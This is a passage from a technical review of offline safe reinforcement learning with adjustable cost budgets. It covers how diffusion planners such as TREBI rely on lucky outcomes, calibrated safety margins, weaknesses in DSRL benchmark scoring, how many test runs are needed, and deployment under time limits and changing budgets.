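Sampling more plans makes it more likely that at least one over-budget plan passes because its cost is underestimated. If 20 plans exceed the budget and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing this way, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent, assuming independent errors.

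The proposition also describes the ideal distribution, whereas the planner samples from a softened one that still includes some over-budget trajectories at any finite n. Because TREBI fixes α, the divergence is not guaranteed to stay below the ε in the formulas.

### Plans that count on good luck

More data and better networks would reduce most of these errors, but not the planner's reliance on good luck in random environments. Suppose an agent makes a single choice. The safe action has a reward of 1 and no cost. The risky action has a reward of 2 and leads with equal probability to a state with no cost or to one with a cost of 10. The recorded agents chose each action half the time. With a budget of 5 and α = 1, the ideal distribution removes the unlucky outcome and weights the other two by the exponential of their returns:

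| Outcome | Recorded share | Return | Cost | Share in the plan | Share in real runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 50% | 1 | 0 | 42% | 42% |
| Risky action, lucky | 25% | 2 | 0 | 58% | 29% |
| Risky action, unlucky | 25% | 2 | 10 | 0% | 29% |

The risky action appears in 58 per cent of plans, always with a lucky outcome. The real agent can take the same action but cannot control its outcome, so about 29 per cent of its runs exceed the budget, compared with 25 per cent of the recorded runs. If the planner samples four plans and picks the one with the highest return, it chooses the risky action 97 per cent of the time, and 48 per cent of real runs exceed the budget.

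None of this contradicts the cost bound, because every planned trajectory has a cost of 0 and its estimated cost is exactly right. The error is the proof's claim that the policy derived from the plan has zero probability of exceeding the budget under the recorded dynamics. In the example, that probability is 29 per cent, however large the dataset is.

The average cost of the real runs is only 2.9, so this policy would satisfy a constraint on average cost, but only because of the particular numbers in this example. If the unlucky outcome cost 100 instead of 10, the plan would be the same and the average cost would be 29.

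The coverage condition also fails to reveal the problem. Because 75 per cent of the recorded runs are within budget, the condition is met whenever ε is at least 0.29. The only policy that never exceeds the budget is the one that always takes the safe action, and its divergence from the data is ln 2, or 0.69. When ε is between 0.29 and 0.69, there is a safe distribution of trajectories within the limit, but no policy within the limit is safe.

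The proof's statement can also fail without randomness if the policy depends only on the current state. Suppose two recorded runs reach the same state halfway through. One has a cost of 1 before that state and 9 after it, and the other has 9 before and 1 after. Both fit a budget of 10, but the policy could follow the higher-cost half of each, for a total cost of 18. TREBI avoids this by tracking the remaining budget.

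### What research on outcome conditioning has found

The same problem affects any method that selects recorded runs by their outcome and copies the actions. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates it with a gambling task that has three actions, recorded equally often. One action always earns 1. A second sometimes earns 1 but averages −2.5. A policy that copies the runs with a reward of 1 takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, no matter how much data it has.

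They also prove that, with unlimited data, copying reliably achieves a requested outcome exactly when selecting the runs with that outcome leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. In the example above, the condition fails because the risky action is lucky half the time in all the records but every time in the runs that stayed within budget.

Asking a policy for a different outcome doesn't always improve its results. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give an example with two actions and returns of 0 or 1. Suppose one action succeeds 90 per cent of the time but makes up 10 per cent of the records, while the other succeeds 10 per cent of the time and makes up the rest. Successful runs then contain both actions equally often, so a policy that copies them succeeds half the time. Always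 taking the better action would succeed 90 per cent of the time, but asking for a higher return can't close the gap because 1 is already the maximum.

Russo (2026) proves a more favourable result in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Copying the actions from successful runs, if done exactly, never lowers the success rate, even though the policy "cannot re-create the luck". The example is consistent with this if success means staying within budget. Removing the runs over budget, without weighting by return, leaves the risky action in one third of the remaining runs, and copying those runs reduces real violations from 25 to about 17 per cent.

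Weighting by return makes the policy less safe than the data. In this example, the violation rate exceeds the 25 per cent recorded in the data when α is above ln 2 (about 0.69). A designer can lower α to reduce violations, but even at α = 0, one run in six exceeds the budget.

### Separating actions from luck

Paster and colleagues propose ESPER, which groups trajectories by how the agent behaved, not by how lucky it was. One network is trained to predict the next state from the state, the action and the group. A second network assigns the groups and is trained to make this prediction harder while keeping the groups informative about the actions. ESPER then labels every trajectory with the average return of its group. On the gambling task, ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0, while a decision transformer earned −0.02. On Connect Four against a random opponent, ESPER scored 0.99 and the decision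 transformer scored 0.80.

With a budget, the label would have to match the type of constraint. The risky group's average cost is 5, which just fits a budget of 5, but half of its runs exceed that budget. Under a per-trajectory constraint, the share of runs that exceed the budget would be a better label.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER doesn't account for random rewards, and that two very different kinds of behaviour can have the same average return. Their method describes each trajectory with a learned code and requires the code to contain no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and action already provide. When the policy runs, it samples many codes and uses the one with the highest predicted return. Neither method includes a cost budget, so a designer would have to add a cost prediction to the step that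 selects the code.

A planner can also keep the dynamics fixed and optimise only the actions. TREBI's second derivation uses probabilistic inference, and Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that exact inference matches the control problem only when the dynamics are deterministic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the formula that exact inference uses when they are random. The value of an action is its reward plus

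κ log E[exp(V/κ)],

where V is the value of the next state and κ is a temperature. If V is equally likely to be 0 or 10 and κ = 1, this gives 9.3, whereas the true average is 5. The survey's remedy is to consider only distributions that keep the real transition probabilities. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) calls this restriction vital if the policy is to be meaningful in the actual environment.

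A diffusion planner could approximate this with a second model that predicts the next state from the current state and action alone. Before executing a plan, the program would simulate the plan's actions many times and reject the plan if too many runs exceeded the budget. In the example, ten simulations of the risky action would have a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one unlucky outcome.

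Another option is to predict a range of outcomes instead of an average. *RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) trains a network to predict the distribution of returns for a noisy plan, and guides the denoising by the average of the worst outcomes. The operator can change the level of caution without retraining. RS-Diffuser has no cost budget, but the same technique could estimate the tenth of outcomes with the highest cost. However, the network takes the planned future states as input, and if these already include the lucky one, it will correctly predict that nothing can go wrong. Giving it only the current state and action would avoid this.

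### Estimating cost from the records

The simplest form of off-policy evaluation, importance weighting, gives more weight to recorded runs whose actions the new policy would take more often than the policy that produced the data. In the example, the new policy takes the risky action 58 per cent of the time instead of 50, so each risky run gets a weight of 0.58/0.50, or 1.16. The unlucky runs are 25 per cent of the data, and their weighted share is 29 per cent. The estimate is right because it includes these runs, which the planner ignored.

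The weights multiply with each choice, so they spread further apart in longer runs. After 50 such choices, a run that always took the risky action has a weight of about 1,080, and one that always took the safe action has a weight of about 0.0003. A handful of runs then determines the estimate. The calculation also requires the probability of each recorded action under the new policy, and getting it from a diffusion planner requires generating many plans at every recorded state.

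Other forms of off-policy evaluation train a cost critic for the new policy. This avoids the large weights, but the critic must again estimate costs for actions that the data doesn't contain. Chemingui and colleagues call off-policy evaluation highly unstable, but a single evaluation before deployment is still worthwhile because its errors can't build up as they can during training.

### Pessimistic cost estimates

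A designer can deliberately overestimate costs, as CPQ does for actions outside the data. For a planning method, the designer could instead train several cost predictors on different samples of the records and use the highest prediction for each plan. With a budget of 12, this would rule out a plan whose five predicted costs are 8, 9, 9, 10 and 14, even though their average is 10.

Disagreement between predictors mostly reflects a lack of data. Given enough records of the risky action, all five would predict an expected cost of 5, so even the highest prediction would fit the budget. Guarding against bad luck requires an estimate of the high-cost outcomes, such as a high percentile of cost. Networks trained on similar data can also make the same mistake, so their predictions can agree and still be wrong.

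### Guarantees from a finite dataset

The error e in O3SRL's guarantee includes the offline learner's error. Chemingui and colleagues expect the learner's error to shrink as 1/√n for n records with good coverage, so four times as much data would roughly halve it.

A small e doesn't mean that the policy meets the budget. From the definition of an approximate solution, it follows that the average cost can exceed the budget by up to

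(extra return + 2e) / λ_max,

where the extra return is what the policy earns beyond the best policy within budget, and λ_max is the largest multiplier allowed. If the extra return is 3, e is 1 and λ_max is 5, the average can be 1 over budget. That may be acceptable with a budget of 30 but not with a budget of 5.

Sequence models need even more data. In the bound by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the error due to limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of records, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. They also construct a deterministic task with H steps in which conditioning on return needs around 10^(H/2) recorded trajectories to improve on the behaviour policy. Methods that learn from single transitions can avoid this by stitching together parts of different trajectories.

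### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration measures how large a safety margin a predictor needs, without changing it. It assumes no particular form for the errors, which suits neural networks. The designer sets aside n runs not used in training and calculates the actual cost minus the predicted cost for each. The designer then sorts these errors in increasing order. For the margin to cover the error on a new run with probability 1 − a, it is set to the error at position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up. With 99 runs and a = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 3, a plan must have a predicted cost of at most 9 to fit a budget of 12.

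The new run's cost is then below its prediction plus 3 at least 90 per cent of the time, if the run comes from the same source as the calibration runs. This is a probabilistic constraint, and stricter versions need more data. Raising the probability to 99 per cent requires at least 99 calibration runs, and with exactly 99, the margin is the largest error among them.

The common-source requirement is hard to meet offline, because the calibration runs come from the behaviour policy and the runs at deployment come from a new one. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) uses weighted calibration to handle the same difficulty in a different setting. In the luck example, suppose the predictor gives a cost of 0 for every run. A margin of 0 covers 75 per cent of the recorded runs, but only 71 per cent of the new policy's runs, and 52 per cent if the planner picks the best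 of four plans. Weighting the calibration runs corrects this, but the weights are the same ones that become very uneven in off-policy evaluation.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to offline reinforcement learning. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) seeks distribution-free guarantees for offline safe reinforcement learning, and *UNIQ* (2026) uses conformal calibration to adjust how conservative an offline learner is.

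When operators can choose the budget, the margin also has to suit the budgets they request. A 90 per cent guarantee holds on average over all the runs it covers. If a fifth of requests are for very low budgets, half of those runs could fail and the overall success rate would still be 90 per cent, provided every other run succeeded. Designers should therefore calibrate separately for low, medium and high budgets, with enough calibration runs in each range.

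## Testing a policy across budgets

Bounds and calibrated margins depend on assumptions about the data, so a designer should also run the finished policy many times, in a simulator if the real environment is too risky. Most published tests use the DSRL benchmark. Its standard score averages over runs, trained policies and budgets, so a policy can pass even if it always exceeds its smallest budget.

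### The tasks and their data

In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) collected about 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks in three simulator families. The same group developed CDT.

| Simulator | Tasks | Number | Trajectories | Test budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | A point robot or car reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or drives in a circle | 16 | 40,310 | 20, 40, 80 |
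| Safety-Gymnasium | Five simulated robots move under a speed limit | 5 | 11,399 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | A ball, car, drone or ant runs or circles | 8 | 14,498 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | A car drives on three kinds of road in three densities of traffic | 9 | 9,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

The data come from several online safe learning algorithms, each trained on every task while the cost limit was gradually raised or lowered. The recorded runs were merged, and trajectories were removed from crowded parts of the plot of return against cost.

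DSRL is a fairly favourable test for a policy with an adjustable budget because its data come from agents that were trying to respect many different limits, and so cover a wide range of costs. A company's own records may come from agents that followed one limit or none. Because DSRL's data were thinned, the share of its trajectories within a budget is also a poor guide to the share in other datasets.

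Results also depend on the simulator. The circling tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym have almost the same definition, but CDT's cost for the circling car was 0.95 times the budget in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 1.73 and 2.53 times in the two Safety-Gymnasium versions. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to Safety-Gymnasium's longer runs and shorter time steps.

### The two scores

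DSRL rescales return and cost so that results from different tasks fit in one table:

normalised return = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalised cost = (C + k) / (b + k).

R and C are the policy's average return and cost, and b is the budget. r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest recorded returns for the task, and k is a small positive number that avoids division by zero when the budget is 0. The published formula also multiplies the return by 100, but the tables show it as a fraction.

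A low normalised return isn't always a poor result, because the highest recorded return may come from a trajectory far over budget. In the four-trajectory example, returns run from 2 to 8. At a budget of 5, the best recorded trajectory within budget is B, with a return of 4. A policy that always ran B would match the best safe behaviour in the records, but its normalised return would be only (4 − 2)/(8 − 2) = 0.33. PF(b), the best recorded return within the budget, is a fairer reference point than the highest recorded return.

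The standard protocol tests each method at three budgets, with three random seeds per budget and 20 episodes per seed, so each reported score averages 180 episodes. A method that trains one policy per budget needs three separately trained policies for each budget, one per seed. A method counts as safe on a task if its average normalised cost is at most 1.

### What an average hides

Three policies can have the same average cost and pose very different risks. Here each has ten runs with a budget of 10:

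| Costs of the ten runs | Normalised cost | Runs over budget | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs at 10 | 1.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Nine at 0, one at 100 | 1.0 | 10% | 90 |
| Nine at 11, one at 1 | 1.0 | 90% | 1 |

All three pass, but only the first meets a per-trajectory constraint.

Averaging over budgets can hide the fact that a policy ignores the budget. For example, a policy that has a cost of 17 whatever the budget has normalised costs of 1.70, 0.85 and 0.43 at budgets of 10, 20 and 40. These average 0.99, so the policy passes even though it exceeds the smallest budget by 70 per cent in every run. A constant cost of 34 also passes with the Safety-Gymnasium budgets of 20, 40 and 80.

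Averaging over seeds causes a similar problem. If three trained policies have normalised costs of 0.3, 0.3 and 2.1, their average is 0.9, but an operator deploys only one of them, which could be the one at 2.1.

### How much 60 runs can establish

At a single budget, the DSRL protocol provides 60 runs. Suppose none of them exceeds the budget. If the true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

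p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

The test therefore can't rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that nearly one run in 20 exceeds the budget. When no test run exceeds the budget, the upper limit on the violation rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs. A designer needs 299 runs without a violation to support a claim that fewer than 1 per cent of runs exceed the budget, and about 3,000 to support a claim of fewer than 0.1 per cent.

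The average cost is hard to measure when a few runs have very high costs. If one run in 50 has a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of 0, the true average is 20, twice a budget of 10. But a test of 60 runs has a 30 per cent chance of including no high-cost runs, and the measured average would then be 0.

The test runs in DSRL aren't fully independent either, because they come from policies trained with only three seeds. If one training run in five produces an unsafe policy, the chance that all three policies are safe is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. Even if all three are safe, the share of training runs that produce an unsafe policy could be as high as 63 per cent, again at 95 per cent confidence. More test runs per policy can't lower that limit. A designer who retrains regularly needs more seeds, while one who will deploy a single finished policy needs more test runs of that policy.

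### TREBI's tests in 2023

Lin and colleagues judged their planner, TREBI, against a per-trajectory constraint, so they plotted the costs of individual runs. They used 13 datasets from seven simulated environments, and none of the datasets came from agents trained to respect a limit. For each dataset, they tested five budgets, from 20 to 100 per cent of a maximum, with 60 runs per budget.

The results appear as box plots, which mark the median, the middle half of the runs, the outliers and the average. For a policy with nine runs at 0 and one at 100, a box plot at a budget of 10 would show a flat box at 0 and a single point at ten times the budget, making the violation easy to see. But the plots do not give violation rates as numbers, so comparing two methods that both have a few outliers takes some guesswork.

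Lin and colleagues compared TREBI with BCQ-Lagrangian, CPQ, BCORLE(λ) and BCQ-Sauté, retraining the first two for each budget because they handle only fixed ones. They report that TREBI broke the constraint less often overall, with competitive returns, and that most of its runs met the budget on most tasks. The other methods' costs varied widely from run to run, with serious violations at low budgets. TREBI also failed to meet low budgets on some Hopper and Walker2d datasets.

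The largest budgets were fairly easy to meet on average. In the walking and running tasks, the maximum budget equaled an unconstrained planner's average cost, so a planner that ignored cost would have scored about 1.0 there. Keeping every run within that budget is harder, because an unconstrained planner's cost varies around its average.

A second experiment drew 100 budgets at random between 0 and the maximum, on the walking and running tasks and the two Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. This is closer to what an operator would do, and about 20 of the 100 budgets should fall below the smallest budget in the main tests. The experiment left out the two fixed-budget methods, which would have needed retraining 100 times. Lin and colleagues say that TREBI did consistently well across budgets, but they again report the results only as plots. Given the failures at low fixed budgets, that claim seems too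 strong for the low end of the range.

### Later comparisons on DSRL

More recent papers mostly report how many DSRL tasks a method completes within the limit on average. Their conditions differ:

| Method | Who ran the test | Budgets | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe runs | Liu and colleagues | DSRL standard | 31 of 38 |
| CDT | Liu and colleagues | DSRL standard | 21 of 38 |
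| B2R | Su and colleagues | DSRL standard | 35 of 38 |
| SDGD | Chen and colleagues | 10 | 36 of 38 |
| FISOR | Chen and colleagues | 10 | 27 of 38 |
| CAPS | Chen and colleagues | 10 | 21 of 38 |
| CCAC | Chen and colleagues | 10 | 20 of 38 |
| CPQ | Chen and colleagues | 10 | 17 of 38 (printed as 14) |
| CDT | Chen and colleagues | 10 | 16 of 38 |
| TREBI | Chen and colleagues | 10 | 14 of 38 (printed as 15) |

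In the table in Chen and colleagues' paper, all the printed totals except those for CPQ and TREBI match a count of the rows.

The table isn't enough to determine whether SDGD is better than B2R. SDGD's main comparison used only a limit of 10. That is half the smallest standard budget for Safety-Gymnasium, which made the test stricter on 21 of the 38 tasks, but a single limit gives little evidence of how well SDGD adapts. Chen and colleagues also tested a single trained SDGD model at limits of 10, 20 and 30 on just four tasks, and it stayed within all three limits. B2R was tested at three budgets on every task, but in the main tests a new model was trained for each budget.

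BC-Safe, in the first row, deserves more attention than it usually gets. It discards every recorded trajectory over the budget and imitates the rest. It has no critic, planner or cost input, yet it was within the limit on ten more tasks than CDT in the same tests. (According to the paper's text, BC-Safe was below the limit on all tasks, but the paper's table lists seven exceptions.) However, it needs retraining for each budget and has lower returns, averaging 0.34 in Safety-Gymnasium and 0.18 in MetaDrive, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 for CDT. B2R is slightly safer than BC-Safe and has much higher driving returns, averaging 0.42 in Safety-Gymnasium and 0.72 in MetaDrive. There is little reason to use a complicated method that can't beat BC-Safe at any budget, except to avoid retraining.

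Counting safe tasks also favours policies that do almost nothing. In Chen and colleagues' tests, CCAC and CPQ stayed within the limit on all nine driving tasks, but their normalised returns on those tasks were all negative, meaning they earned less than the worst recorded run. Those nine tasks make up nearly half of the tasks on which CCAC was safe, and more than half of those on which CPQ was. On about 20 tasks, counting ties, SDGD had the highest return of the methods that stayed within the limit. Its average return over all tasks was 0.33, slightly below the 0.35 of FISOR and CAPS, which exceeded the limit more often.

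A small change in the threshold would also change the totals. Six of SDGD's 36 safe tasks had normalised costs between 0.91 and 0.98, and five of TREBI's failures had costs between 1.03 and 1.16. Averaging cost over tasks avoids the threshold, but a few extreme results then dominate the average. Two tasks in which a car presses buttons account for a third of CCAC's average of 5.38 times the limit.

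RCDT and QPT, the two sequence models that add critics, also did better than earlier methods on DSRL, but in their developers' own tests.

### CDT's score in different papers

In its original paper, CDT stayed within a budget of 10 on all five tasks. It met the limit on 21 of 38 tasks under the standard DSRL protocol and on 16 of 38 in Chen and colleagues' tests. Su and colleagues report the same CDT scores as DSRL, so their table isn't a separate replication.

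The stricter limit alone doesn't explain CDT's fall from 21 passes to 16, because CDT passed four tasks only on the stricter test. It passed nine only on the DSRL test and 12 on both. The result therefore changed on 13 of the 38 tasks, or about a third.

If CDT ignored its budget and had the same cost C in both tests, its scores would differ only because of the limits. In Safety-Gymnasium, its score would average C/34.3 over budgets of 20, 40 and 80, but would be C/10 at a limit of 10, which is 3.43 times as high. In the other two families, the score would be 1.71 times as high.

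| Task | DSRL: return | DSRL: cost | Expected cost at 10 if behaviour is unchanged | Chen: return | Chen: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car pressing buttons, level 1 | 0.21 | 1.60 | 5.49 | 0.17 | 7.05 |
| Circling drone | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1.68 | 0.51 | 1.57 |
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 1.90 |
| Running car | 0.99 | 0.65 | 1.11 | 0.34 | 1.44 |
| Running ball | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.99 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

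The change of limit could explain almost all of the difference in cost for the circling drone and most of it for the car pressing buttons. In both cases, this would also mean that CDT hardly reduced its cost when the operator lowered the budget.

The cost limit does not explain the discrepancy for HalfCheetah. The DSRL score implies an average cost of at most about 4 at any of the three budgets, while Chen and colleagues measured 19 after requesting a lower cost. The limit does not explain the running car's return either, because DSRL's average of 0.99 already includes the result at a budget of 10. If the return at that budget had been 0.34, the returns at 20 and 40 would have to average about 1.3, well above the return of the best recorded run. Some other difference must be responsible, perhaps the software, the training time or the return that the testers requested.

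Researchers commonly run their competitors' methods themselves. Lin and colleagues wrote their own version of CPQ because no public code existed, and they built the other three competing methods on an open-source program. Su and colleagues took some scores from DSRL and others from the original developers' code. Even researchers acting in good faith know their own method best and notice sooner when something is wrong with it. TREBI's low scores on DSRL come entirely from tests by developers of competing methods, which is a reason to treat them as less certain than its position in the table suggests.

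### Choosing the budgets to test

A designer's own test should start with the budgets operators are likely to request and add others likely to cause trouble. The budgets should be most closely spaced at the low end, where the same error in cost matters more. In the four-trajectory example, sensible choices would include the recorded costs of 0, 5, 12 and 30, values between them such as 8 and 20, and one above the range, such as 40.

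The evaluation should report results for budgets outside the recorded range separately. At budgets above 30, a good policy should continue to act as it does at 30, because the records contain nothing better. A budget below the lowest cost of any recorded trajectory may be impossible to meet. If that cost is 5 and an operator requests a budget of 3, the best response is to refuse, and the test should check that the system does so rather than count the run as an ordinary failure.

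DSRL includes filters that make its datasets harder. One deletes trajectories in a chosen range of return and cost, so a designer could remove every run with a cost between 10 and 15 and then test at a budget of 12. In the example, this deletes C, and the policy should fall back on B. The same filter can remove the high-return runs from the lower-cost half of the data, which leaves mostly tempting examples. In the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, Liu and colleagues found that this usually raised both cost and return.

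Another filter relabels up to 10 per cent of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward. In Safety-Gymnasium, this filter raised CPQ's costs and sharply reduced its returns. It is a useful check on methods such as CDT that copy the best run within a budget. A third filter varies the amount of data. Most methods had lower costs with more data, and CDT was less sensitive to a shortage of data than BCQ-Lagrangian or CPQ.

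### Recording violations and comparing returns

For each budget, the results should include the share of runs that went over budget, with a confidence interval, the average excess in those runs, and the worst run. The average cost is also worth reporting because some applications only constrain the average. It is best not to pool results across budgets, because good results at a budget of 40 can offset violations at a budget of 10.

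Comparing returns is fair only between policies that are about equally safe. Suppose that at a requested budget of 10, one policy earns a return of 4 and exceeds the budget in 2 per cent of runs, while another earns 5 and exceeds it in 15 per cent. In a simulator, the tester can lower the budget given to the second policy until it exceeds the real limit of 10 in only 2 per cent of runs. If it then earns 4.5, it is the better policy, and the gap between 10 and the lowered budget is the safety margin it needs. If it earns 3.5, its original advantage came from taking more risk.

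BC-Safe, retrained for a few of the budgets, makes a good reference for these returns, alongside PF(b).

### Checking that cost follows the budget

A policy can be safe at every tested budget without adapting its behavior to the budget. In the example, a policy that always runs trajectory A would have no violations but would leave most of the allowed cost unused. To detect this, a tester should plot actual cost against requested budget, using the same starting states and random numbers at each budget so that luck affects the results equally.

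The plot can have flat stretches and jumps even when the policy is perfect. If only the four recorded trajectories are available, a perfect policy under a per-trajectory constraint has a cost of 5 at every budget from 5 up to 12, where it jumps to 12. A flat stretch is a fault only if some available behaviour would have earned more reward within the budget. A cost that falls when the budget rises is harder to justify, unless the lower-cost behaviour also earns more reward.

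Training a separate model for each budget can easily produce such reversals. In MetaDrive, B2R's average cost rose from the lowest budget to the middle one, then fell at the highest. Su and colleagues suggest that filtering at the lowest budget removed many high-cost trajectories. This could explain the low cost there, but not the fall at the highest budget. Each model came from its own training run, so ordinary variation between runs may be part of the reason.

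### Choosing settings without real trials

Published scores can be too optimistic for someone who has only logged data. A researcher with a simulator can train policies with several settings, run each one and keep the best, but an offline designer has to choose a policy before the first real run.

Trying many settings also makes chance successes more likely. Suppose 16 settings all have a true normalised cost of 1.2, and a test measures each with a standard error of 0.2. Each has a 16 per cent chance of appearing to be within the limit, but the chance that at least one does is 94 per cent. A final test therefore needs runs that were not used to choose the settings.

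The strictest approach is to use the same settings for every task, as Liu and colleagues did for CDT across DSRL. A less restrictive one is to develop a rule for choosing settings using related simulated tasks, then apply it unchanged to the target task. Designers can test such a rule on DSRL by choosing settings on 37 tasks, running the remaining one, and repeating this for every task. The resulting score would show what to expect on a new task, which separately tuned results can't do. Budget-conditioned reachability is an obvious candidate for this test because its results depend on its expectile setting.

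Records from the target task can help narrow the choice of settings. A designer can set aside some trajectories, measure each cost predictor's errors on them, and reject settings with large errors near the budgets that operators will request. Off-policy evaluation gives a rough estimate of a new policy's cost. When several settings look about equally good, the one with the lowest estimated cost is the safer choice.

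After that, the designer should fix the settings and the trained policy and run the final test once, in the best simulator available. The sample size has to allow for the number of budgets. With five budgets and a target violation rate below 1 per cent, 299 runs without a violation at each budget would give 95 per cent confidence for each separately, but not for all five together. Getting 95 per cent confidence for all five together takes 99 per cent confidence for each, which requires 459 runs without a violation at each budget, or 2,295 in total.

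## Running the policy under time limits, changing budgets and real traffic

A simulator pauses while a planner computes its next action, so benchmark scores don't show whether the planner is fast enough for real use. Chen and colleagues report 2.1 decisions per second (about 0.48 seconds each) for their planner, SDGD, and 1.1 (about 0.91 seconds each) for TREBI, both on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. These speeds depend on the plan length and the number of denoising steps, which the paper doesn't give alongside them.

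### Systems that can wait for a plan

A car at 50 km/h travels 6.6 metres while SDGD makes one decision and 12.6 metres while TREBI does. If a walking robot needs 50 motor commands per second, SDGD is about 24 times too slow and TREBI about 45 times. Neither is fast enough to steer a car in traffic or keep a walking robot upright. But a ship in the Singapore Strait moves only a few metres in half a second, which makes little difference to its course.

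Each denoising step needs the result of the one before, so more graphics cards can plan for more ships at once but can't finish a single plan much sooner. A designer can instead let the planner choose a route or a target speed every second or so and leave the motor commands to a fast conventional controller. The budget must then also cover any extra cost from the controller departing from the plan.

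Lin and colleagues acknowledge that TREBI needs more computation at deployment than methods without planning. Policies that take the budget as an input mostly avoid this problem because they need only one network pass per action.

### Replanning less often

Executing several actions from each plan can save time. Lin and colleagues tried this with TREBI on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using the medium-replay data. Replanning every four steps instead of every step reduced returns slightly and caused only insignificant violations for most budgets. At 1.1 plans per second, this would cut the planning time for a 1,000-step run from about 15 minutes to under four.

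However, HalfCheetah is a lenient test because its physics are deterministic and a fall doesn't end the run. Going three steps without a new plan is riskier for a robot that has to keep its balance or share a road with other drivers.

Checking less often also lets the agent incur more cost before the plan is corrected. If 6 units of budget remain and a step can cost up to 3, a planner that checks after every step can detect an unexpectedly high cost after at most 3 units. One that checks after every fourth step may not detect it until the agent has incurred 12, twice the remaining budget. A simple safeguard, which takes almost no computation, is to compare actual with predicted cost after every step and abandon the plan when the actual cost is higher.

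With discounting, the update must also count each skipped step separately. After m steps, the remaining budget is

z′ = (z − c₀ − γc₁ − … − γᵐ⁻¹cₘ₋₁) / γᵐ.

If the agent keeps moving while the program computes the next plan, that plan must start from the state the agent will be in when the plan is ready. The program has to predict that state, which adds another source of error.

### Faster samplers

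Lin and colleagues also suggest warm-starting, an idea from Diffuser, in which the program adds a little noise to the previous plan and then removes it, instead of starting from pure noise. This seems risky just after a budget cut, because the new plan starts close to one made for the old, larger budget.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), a paper on constrained offline learning, points to samplers that skip noise levels and to a solver that needs only about ten steps. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plans eight steps ahead with a single denoising step, while Diffuser uses 20 denoising steps. One-step versions of older planners, trained to copy the slower originals, were slightly faster still but lost considerable return.

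These speed comparisons measure return, not compliance with a cost limit. Using fewer denoising steps might harm TREBI's compliance more than its return suggests, because TREBI compares the plan with the budget at every noise level. With a single step, it would make that comparison only once, when the plan is pure noise. SDGD applies the limit through the denoising network itself, which may make it easier to speed up, but Chen and colleagues leave faster sampling to future work.

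Keswani and colleagues measured speed, return and cost together over 1,000 steps of the Walker2d task with a speed limit, but their method, FOCAL, doesn't take a budget.

### Raising and lowering the limit during a run

Chen and colleagues tested SDGD, TREBI and CCAC with a cost limit that rose from 1 to 3 to 10 within an episode. Without retraining, SDGD kept its cost below the current limit and earned more reward as the limit rose. They didn't test a falling limit, which is the harder case.

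When the limit rises, every plan that was within budget stays within budget, so at worst the agent fails to use the extra allowance. Lowering the limit is riskier because the agent may already be committed to exceeding the new one.

The earlier example of two trajectories that meet halfway shows where the difficulty begins. B and C both reach the shared state at a cost of 4. From there, C's ending costs 8 and B's costs 1. Suppose the agent starts with a budget of 12 and the operator sets a new total at the halfway point:

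| New total budget | Budget left | Endings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | B's and C's |
| 8 | 4 | B's |
| 5 | 1 | B's |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 3 | −1 | None |

The lowest budget the agent can still meet is 5, because it has already spent 4 and needs at least 1 more to finish. It can't meet a budget of 4.5, even though it has spent less than that. It has already exceeded a budget of 3, and no later action can lower the total because costs are never negative.

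A control system should show the operator this minimum and refuse any lower budget, or at least warn that a violation is now certain. The critic that Brahmanage and Kumar train to estimate the lowest cost of finishing could provide the minimum. In a random environment, that critic predicts an average, so the displayed minimum would need a margin.

If operators are likely to cut budgets, the agent also needs to prepare before the cut. For example, if the total budget might drop from 12 to 5 halfway through, the agent shouldn't use 6 in the first half. The simplest precaution is to plan from the start with the lowest budget the operator might set, though this sacrifices some return.

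An instruction such as "the limit is now 3" can also have two meanings. It could set a new total, which the agent in the example has already exceeded, or a fresh allowance for the rest of the run, which B's ending easily stays within. In Chen and colleagues' formal problem, each stretch of a run has its own limit, whereas TREBI tracks one total. If costs are discounted, the program must also divide a change to the original total by γᵗ before adding it to the remaining budget.

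### Fallbacks when no sampled plan fits

Lin and colleagues give no rule for when none of TREBI's sampled plans fits the budget. This can happen because no valid plan exists or because the sampler didn't find one. More sampling helps only in the second case. If one plan in 20 would fit, four samples have a 19 per cent chance of including at least one, and 64 samples have a 96 per cent chance. But with more samples, more plans also pass the budget check because their costs were underestimated.

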